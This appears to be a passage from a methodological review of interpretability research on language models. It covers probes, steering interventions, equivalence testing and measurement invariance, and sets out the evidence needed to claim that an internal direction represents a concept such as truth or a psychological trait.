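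Seventeen models, several from the same families, are too few to estimate correlations precisely. Jung and colleagues also used an older moral questionnaire and studied answers instead of activations. Even so, a direction that changes questionnaire answers may not change the advice a model gives, and researchers would need to test that separately. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues more generally that matching internal directions to everyday categories such as belief is too fragile without tests of behaviour in many contexts.

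### From one psychological scale to six others

Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, tested a network of relations at once. They used 272 Taiwanese students' answers to seven scales covering personality, empathy, loneliness, mood and similar traits. The scales contain 114 questions and yield 16 scores per person, which gives 120 correlations between pairs of scores. The researchers gave a model one student's answers to one scale and asked it to answer the other six as that student. They repeated this with each scale in turn, using 14 versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5.

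The larger models' answers reproduced the pattern of human correlations, but with stronger correlations. Hsu and colleagues measured this by the slope of a line relating the models' correlations to the human ones, where 1 means equal strength. The slope for Qwen 14B Instruct was 1.53. Noise in the students' answers weakens the human correlations, but the larger models' slopes were still 1.19 to 1.39 after a correction for this noise at the level of whole scales.

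Hsu and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in the activations, using two methods that gave different results. In the first, they built a direction for each of the 16 traits. They gave the model a complete set of 114 answers, with one trait's questions set to the maximum or the minimum and the rest random, then took the difference between the average activations in the two cases. If the model organises the traits as people do, the cosines between directions should follow the human correlations. The two sets of values correlated at 0.66 in Qwen 14B Instruct, but at 0.14 or lower in all seven base models.

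The second method trained probes to predict students' answers from the model's activations, then calculated the correlations among the predicted scores. These correlations matched the human pattern at 0.73 to 0.84 in all nine models tested. Qwen 14B Base reached 0.82, although its directions had shown almost no human-like structure (0.13).

Part of this difference arises because the probes are trained on the students' answers, so their predictions can inherit correlations from those answers that the model doesn't represent. In one control, Hsu and colleagues shuffled the students' scores so that they no longer matched the activations. Related probes for whole traits still produced an average slope of 0.70, compared with 1.96 for the real data, so most, but not all, of the signal came from the match between students and activations.

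The probes also exaggerate the strength of the correlations. Their slopes were 1.38 to 1.77, compared with 0.52 to 1.53 for the models' answers. This gap might suggest that models express only part of a strong internal structure. To check, Hsu and colleagues constructed activations from the human correlations, added noise and ran the same analysis. The slope should have been 1, but it ranged from 1.03 with little noise to 1.56 with a lot. Subtracting an estimate of this inflation from the real slopes left values between −0.09 and 0.66. These values are rough because the noise estimate came from the direction analysis, not the probes.

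Across the 14 models, those with a more human-like arrangement of directions tended to give more exaggerated answers (correlation 0.68). The correlation was 0.90 among the seven instruction-tuned models and 0.17 among the seven base models, but these groups are small and the models come from only two families. The choice of layer also mattered. Qwen 14B Instruct's correlation with the human matrix fell from 0.66 at the selected layer to 0.51 at 60 per cent depth.

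Hsu and colleagues also tried steering. In one run on Llama 8B Instruct, the effects of 16 fitted directions on the 16 traits resembled the human correlations only weakly (0.28, *p* = 0.009). Directions from the high–low contrast gave 0.14, which was not significant. Hsu and colleagues call these experiments exploratory and don't claim that the directions produce the models' answers about the students.

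### What an intervention on activations adds

A probe can read information that the model never uses. Transformers trained on sequences of balanced brackets are a clean example because the correct structure is known. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* finds that a bracket's depth, its distance from its partner and the most recent unclosed bracket are all decodable but play different causal roles. *Representation Without Control* (2026) reports a similar gap in a Gemma model for the realization effect, in which people take less risk after a realised loss than after one that exists only on paper. A linear probe could read the relevant condition from the activations, but steering along the probe's direction didn't control the model's numerical answers. Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava examine the same distinction for logical validity in *When Decodability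 Is Not Enough* (2026). Klein cites it among studies showing that a probe's accuracy need not reflect what the model uses.

Interventions can expose such unused information, but they are worse at detecting a mixed direction. Suppose the model in the toy example answers "true" whenever an activation's first coordinate exceeds 1. The continent direction (0, 1) separates true from false perfectly on Set B, but adding any amount of it never changes an answer, so the intervention correctly shows that the model doesn't use this direction. The statement "Rome is in Kenya" has the activation (0, 3). Adding *d*A moves it to (2, 3) and adding *d*B moves it to (2, 6), so both change the answer to "true". Direction *d*B passes the causal test even though it contains more continent than truth, because its continent component has no effect on the answer.

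In real models, the extra part may also affect the answer. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) studied whether models judge an argument valid because its conclusion is believable. All ten models showed this bias when they answered directly, with values from 0.063 to 0.418 on a scale where 0 means no bias. When they reasoned step by step before answering, the bias fell to between −0.006 and 0.147. The models' internal directions for validity and plausibility were closely aligned, and adding the plausibility direction changed judgements of validity. A researcher who had mistaken the plausibility direction for a validity direction could have taken that change as confirmation that the label was right.

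The intervention may also be imprecise. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2025) compares methods by how completely they change the target property and how little they change anything else, and finds a trade-off between the two in every method. If an intervention is incomplete, a property that the model uses can look unused. If it also changes other properties, those can produce the observed effect. Sadeghi and Becker found that the best direction for reading a property usually differs from the best one for steering it, so a failed steering experiment is also ambiguous.

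Even successful steering doesn't show what the model does when nobody intervenes. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) examines cases in which a probe finds the correct answer in the activations but the model gives that answer a low probability. Late in the training of two Pythia models, steering towards the probe's answer corrected many of these errors, but the paper concludes that its tests don't identify why the unmodified model chose the wrong answer. Steering strongly enough towards an answer may produce it even if the model doesn't normally reach it that way.

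An intervention provides discriminant evidence only if the researcher also measures outcomes that should stay the same. For the 200 events, the researcher could remove the unpleasantness direction from the wrongness direction, add what remains to the activations, and ask the model how wrong and how unpleasant each event is. If the direction represents wrongness, only the wrongness ratings should change. Repeating the test with the unpleasantness direction should change only the unpleasantness ratings. Using both sentences and stories would show whether either effect depends on the format.

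## Deciding what mixed results allow one to claim

Few structures pass every test. A truth probe might transfer to statements about animals but not to statements about novels, or rank statements correctly under every wrapper while its threshold works under only one. The claims a researcher can still make depend on the standard set for each test, and a researcher who sets the standards after seeing the results can usually find ones that the data meet.

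### Setting the pass mark in advance

A criterion for passing must specify a measure, a limit and the sources of uncertainty to account for. For the truth design, the criterion could be that moving from plain statements to question–answer items changes the AUROC by less than 0.03, after accounting for uncertainty from the choice of facts. Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, proposes that researchers register such a criterion before they generate the test data.

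The equivalence limit should be the smallest difference that would matter to someone using the result. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) tests whether eight models in one tier are equivalent and sets the limit at 5 percentage points, because the gap between tiers is 30 to 48 points. It also reports results for limits of 3 and 7 points, so readers can see whether the verdict depends on the limit.

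A limit of 0.03 on the fall in AUROC allows a larger relative increase in errors when AUROC starts high. A fall from 0.98 to 0.95 raises the share of misordered pairs from 2 to 5 per cent, while a fall from 0.70 to 0.67 raises it only from 30 to 33 per cent. AUROC also stays the same when all the scores shift by the same amount, so a claim that one threshold works everywhere needs its own limit, for example on the share of true statements that the probe flags as false.

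### Why a non-significant difference is not invariance

Mechanistic Validity is a framework for judging claims about circuits, the parts of a network that supposedly carry out a particular computation. Its *Criterion M2* covers invariance. To check that a metric doesn't depend on the prompt template, the researcher runs a Welch analysis of variance, which compares group averages without assuming equal variances. The metric passes if the *p*-value is above 0.05.

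Sassenhagen and Alday found this error in checks on matched items, which treated a non-significant difference as evidence that the items matched. Such a check is easier to pass with a small sample. A metric that differs between two templates by 0.3 standard deviations would pass about nine times in ten with ten items per template, but almost never with 500.

The criterion's test across models has a similar weakness. A classifier trained on GPT-2 Small counts as invariant if its F1 score on another model is substantially above chance. Such a score shows that some information transfers, but the classifier could still be much less accurate on the second model. The framework is better justified in ruling out claims about other architectures when nobody has tested invariance.

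Factor analysts make the same mistake when they infer invariance from a non-significant increase in χ². *Evaluating Equivalence Testing Methods for Measurement Invariance* (2020) describes this as common practice and examines an equivalence test as a replacement.

### Testing for equivalence

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the difference is at least as large as the margin δ, and the data have to reject that assumption. The usual version consists of two one-sided tests, one against a difference of −δ or lower and the other against +δ or higher. Both reject at the 5 per cent level exactly when the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely between −δ and +δ. In large samples, this means

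|difference| + 1.645 × standard error < δ

The table applies the rule to differences in AUROC with a margin of 0.03.

| Difference | Standard error | 90 per cent interval | Significantly different from zero? | Equivalent within 0.03? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.013 to 0.053 | No | Not shown |
| 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.012 to 0.028 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | −0.003 to 0.013 | No | Yes |
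| 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.044 to 0.076 | Yes | No, the difference exceeds the margin |

The Welch rule would pass the first row and fail the second, which is backwards if differences below 0.03 are unimportant. In the first row, the true difference could be zero or 0.05, so the result is inconclusive.

With this margin, a study whose standard error is above 0.018 can't show equivalence even if the observed difference is zero. A study needs a standard error of about 0.010 to have an 80 per cent chance of showing equivalence when the true difference is zero. At an AUROC of 0.90, that requires about 1,000 true and 1,000 false items in each of two separate item sets, by a common approximation. With 100 of each, the standard error is 0.032. These figures assume independent items, not paraphrases of the same facts. Using the same facts in both formats reduces the number needed, because part of the sampling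 error cancels out.

Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, describe a comparison with too few training runs to have much chance of showing equivalence. Two ways of training an image model had AUROCs within 0.006 of each other, but with two runs per method and a margin of 0.01, the equivalence test gave a *p*-value of 0.33. In simulations based on the observed variation, the test had about a 3 per cent chance of passing. Even if the methods were identical, each would have needed 12 runs for an 80 per cent chance.

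More runs would not have shown whether the result holds on other test sets. Knopov and Shvai point out that when a method happens to suit a particular test set, retraining doesn't average that advantage away. The same applies to refitting a probe with new random seeds, because the resulting standard error doesn't include variation from the choice of items and item sets.

An equivalence result also applies only to the procedures compared. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, trained probes to identify which tokens a model would predict badly, beyond what its output confidence revealed. A small neural network and a linear probe performed equivalently across ten models, within a margin of 0.03 in partial rank correlation. But after Carmichael tuned the network's settings, it beat the linear probe by more than 0.03 in six of the seven models with a clear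 signal. The earlier result therefore didn't establish that linear probes do as well as nonlinear probes in general.

A claim about several item sets has to pass a test on each of them. Each test can keep the 5 per cent significance level, because the claim stands only if all of them pass, but more tests make that less likely. If four independent tests each have an 80 per cent chance of passing, the chance that all four pass is 41 per cent.

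### Narrowing the claim

If the probe passes on cities, elements and animals but fails on novels, the simplest response is to drop novels from the claim. This makes the claim less useful, and it may also be exaggerated. Suppose all four topics have the same true AUROC and each estimate has a standard error of 0.03. Dropping the lowest estimate would raise the average by about 0.01 through chance alone. The researcher should therefore justify the narrower population without referring to the scores, for instance as "statements about things that exist outside fiction", and test the narrower claim on new items.

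Narrowing the claim is harder for a detector in use, because someone has to recognise the inputs it doesn't cover. A length check is enough for a deception probe that works only on short conversations, but there is no similar check for one that works only on "ordinary" deception.

Mechanistic Validity calls a finding from one prompt distribution a "local result". Under its *Criterion E5*, a claim of robustness requires reporting at least one further test, on new prompts, another model size or a held-out task. Each test supports extending the finding only to the conditions it covers, so success on paraphrases is little evidence that the finding holds in a larger model.

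### Freeing some indicators

When only some indicators differ between groups, the researcher can let their parameters vary by group and claim partial rather than full invariance. The remaining indicators, whose parameters are held equal, anchor a common scale. According to *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026), which cites Byrne, Shavelson and Muthén (1989), partial scalar invariance is enough to compare group averages on the construct.

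The freed indicators can themselves be informative. *Delegation Asymmetry in Agentic Recommender Systems* (2026) reports on a seven-item questionnaire about AI agents in online dating, given in English and another language. Two items, both about being approached by an agent, failed the invariance test. With all items held equal across languages, the estimated language difference was close to zero because two effects cancelled out. Freeing the two items barely changed the main results, but it showed that English-language respondents were more receptive overall and less likely to endorse those two items at a given level of receptivity.

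When probe scores shift by different amounts between item sets, comparing the sets requires an assumption about which probes are sound. For example, four probes might all have a loading of 1 and average scores that are higher by 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.6 on a new item set. Using the first two as anchors implies that the new set contains no more of the construct than the old one, while using the last two implies that it contains 0.6 more. Both interpretations fit the averages perfectly, so choosing between them requires texts with known labels.

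Researchers often use the data to choose which constraints to release. *The Effect of Design Thinking on Creative & Innovation Processes* (2026), for example, frees the parameter with the largest discrepancy, then the next, until the χ² difference is no longer significant. In a small sample this procedure stops early, so some of the parameters still held equal as anchors may differ between the groups. Freeing indicators also leaves the raw scores unchanged, so if only one of four probes shifts by 0.6, the average of all four still shifts by 0.15.

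### Averaging over wrappers or splitting the construct

A decision study shows how many wrappers a researcher must average over to get a stable ranking of models. Averaging is reasonable when the claim is about the average. But a mean can hide a reversal under one wrapper, as it did in the invented transfer matrix, so the researcher should also report the lowest value. A detector benefits from averaging only if it processes every text under every wrapper, which multiplies the computation needed.

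If failures follow a pattern, the construct may be too broad. Ying and colleagues included a set in which the model had to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement went against the instruction and counted as a lie. A probe trained on this set had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary kinds of truth. The labels explain part of this reversal, because a probe that detected plain truth would have learned the opposite sign from them. It would be clearer to treat "the statement is true" and "the answer is what the user asked for" as two constructs and label every item for both.

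Each new construct needs its own items and its own validation. Splitting can also continue until every item set has its own construct, and then no transfer failure could count against the claim. To prevent this, the researcher should state the rule behind the split and use it to predict which probe will work on a new set. In the same study, five mutually perpendicular directions, extracted one after another, each classified all the kinds of truth well, so the general part of truth was not a single direction either.

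### Keeping only the stable components

Another response is to search the model for components that represent the concept in the same way in every format. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, did this with *attention heads*, the separate units that make up an attention block. They studied seven relations between words, such as antonym, synonym and cause–effect, in Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Qwen 2.5 (7B and 72B). Each prompt gave a few examples of a relation and a word for the model to apply it to. The prompts came in three formats: open-ended in English, open-ended in French or Spanish, and multiple choice in English. There were 50 prompts for each relation in each format, or 1,050 in all.

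The researchers selected heads in two ways:

- *By causal effect.* They scrambled the examples in a prompt so that these no longer showed the relation, then replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts. The head's score was the resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer. Adding up the outputs of the best heads gives a *function vector*, an idea from earlier work by Eric Todd and colleagues.
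- *By RSA.* They computed the similarity between a head's outputs for every pair of prompts and correlated it with a table that had a 1 for pairs with the same relation and a 0 for all others. Adding up the outputs of the best heads gives a *concept vector*.

The two methods mostly chose different heads. Their top 20 lists shared at most four heads in any model. Their top 100 lists shared 28 heads in Llama 8B and 6 in Llama 70B. Random choice would give about 10 and 2, so the two selections are not independent.

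Function vectors depended so strongly on format that, for the same relation, vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly at right angles. In Llama 70B, the average cosine within a format was 0.90 for function vectors and 0.55 for concept vectors, so concept vectors also retain some information about format. Part of their advantage arises because their heads were selected for grouping prompts by relation across these same formats.

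Steering is a more independent test. Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts with three examples of one relation followed by two English–French translations, then added a vector to push the model back to the first relation. Without steering, Llama 70B favoured the French translation of "salty" and gave its antonym, "sweet", a probability of 2 per cent. The table shows which token's probability rose most with an antonym vector, and by how many percentage points.

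| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| French, open-ended | Start of a French antonym, +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| English, multiple choice | Opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

This example favours both kinds of vector, because the researchers had tuned the number of heads and the steering strength on antonym prompts. Across relations, function vectors had larger effects when the formats matched, while concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects. Concept vectors from English prompts also promoted Spanish antonyms in Spanish prompts, which suggests that they represent the relation and that the context determines the output language.

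A drawback of this approach is that the stable components may not be the ones the model relies on most. Opiełka and colleagues found that concept vectors had little effect when prompts contained no examples. When they moved head outputs between formats in Llama 70B, none of the five most effective heads was a top concept-vector head in any of the six pairings. They concluded that concept-vector heads don't appear to drive behaviour in these tasks.

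A later study, *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026), qualifies that conclusion. It tested 17 models on completing abstract sequences, such as AAABAAA followed by B, while removing heads in order of their scores. Removing concept-vector heads lowered accuracy by up to 20.7 percentage points more than removing the same number of random heads, compared with 42.6 points for function-vector heads. The task was different, and the 20.7-point difference appeared only after about a fifth of all heads had been removed. Still, the stable heads matter more than the patching experiments suggested.

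### When the variation is a finding

All these responses treat variation between contexts as a problem. One objection is that a model may really represent a concept differently in different contexts, in which case the variation is a finding that averaging or filtering would remove.

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a "factuality" direction in Gemma 3 27B using yes/no questions on general topics. After a prompt announcing "opposite day", with two examples of reversed answers, false answers scored higher on this direction than true ones. They concluded that the direction might reflect which answer is appropriate in context, so they refitted it with opposite-day prompts added to the training data.

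The new direction still reversed in longer conversations, but only for some questions. In scripted conversations where the model discussed its own consciousness or claimed spiritual powers, scores reversed for questions about the conversation's topic but stayed roughly the same for general questions. The model's answers also changed, with accuracy falling from 86.4 to 36.4 per cent on the consciousness questions and from 99.0 to 95.0 per cent on general facts. When the script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the scores swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories on similar themes had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role play rather than a change in what the model knows.

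The reversal could mean that the model now represents these claims differently, or that the direction no longer measures factuality for them. Deciding between these explanations requires a design that separates them. Noël's comparison of wrappers did this for a different question by applying every direction to the same prompts, so any difference in score had to come from the directions. Lampinen and colleagues instead kept the direction fixed and changed the context of the questions. Scores on their general questions stayed stable, which makes a wholesale change in the direction's meaning unlikely, but its meaning could still have changed for the topic of the conversation alone.

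A stronger design would fit a new probe inside the conversation, using undisputed facts on neighbouring topics, and apply it to the disputed questions. If the new probe also reversed them, the model's representation of those claims would probably have changed. If it ranked them correctly, the problem would be with the original direction. Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations, but a researcher would need several of each kind to separate a consistent effect of role play from the quirks of one script.

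Which explanation is correct affects what the researcher may claim, but under either one, a fixed direction would label false claims as true in these conversations and so fail as a lie detector. A claim that the direction tracks what the model currently presents as true might still hold.

### Matching claims to evidence

Mechanistic Validity considers a claim only as strong as its support on the weakest dimension, so strong evidence in one row of this table can't make up for missing evidence in another row that the claim depends on. Researchers should set every limit and margin in the table in advance.

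| Claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| The property can be read out from this item set | Success on held-out families, by a clear margin over text-only classifiers |
| The probe works on several named item sets | An AUROC above the limit on every set, without refitting |
| The probe works equally well on two sets | A 90 per cent interval for the difference that lies within the margin and allows for the choice of items |
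| One threshold serves both sets | Differences in intercept and loading within their margins, on labelled items |
| Two sets share a direction | A noise-corrected cosine close to 1, with both reliabilities, and items that break up shared nuisances |
| Two sets share a geometry | RSA above the level for relabelled concepts, an interval from resampling the concepts, and a comparison with a text-only baseline |
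| One model has more of the property than another | The same ranking across a sample of wrappers and item sets |
| The structure is the construct it is named after | Little response when only a nuisance changes, and agreement with a different kind of measure |
| The model uses the structure | An intervention that changes the predicted outcomes and leaves others alone |
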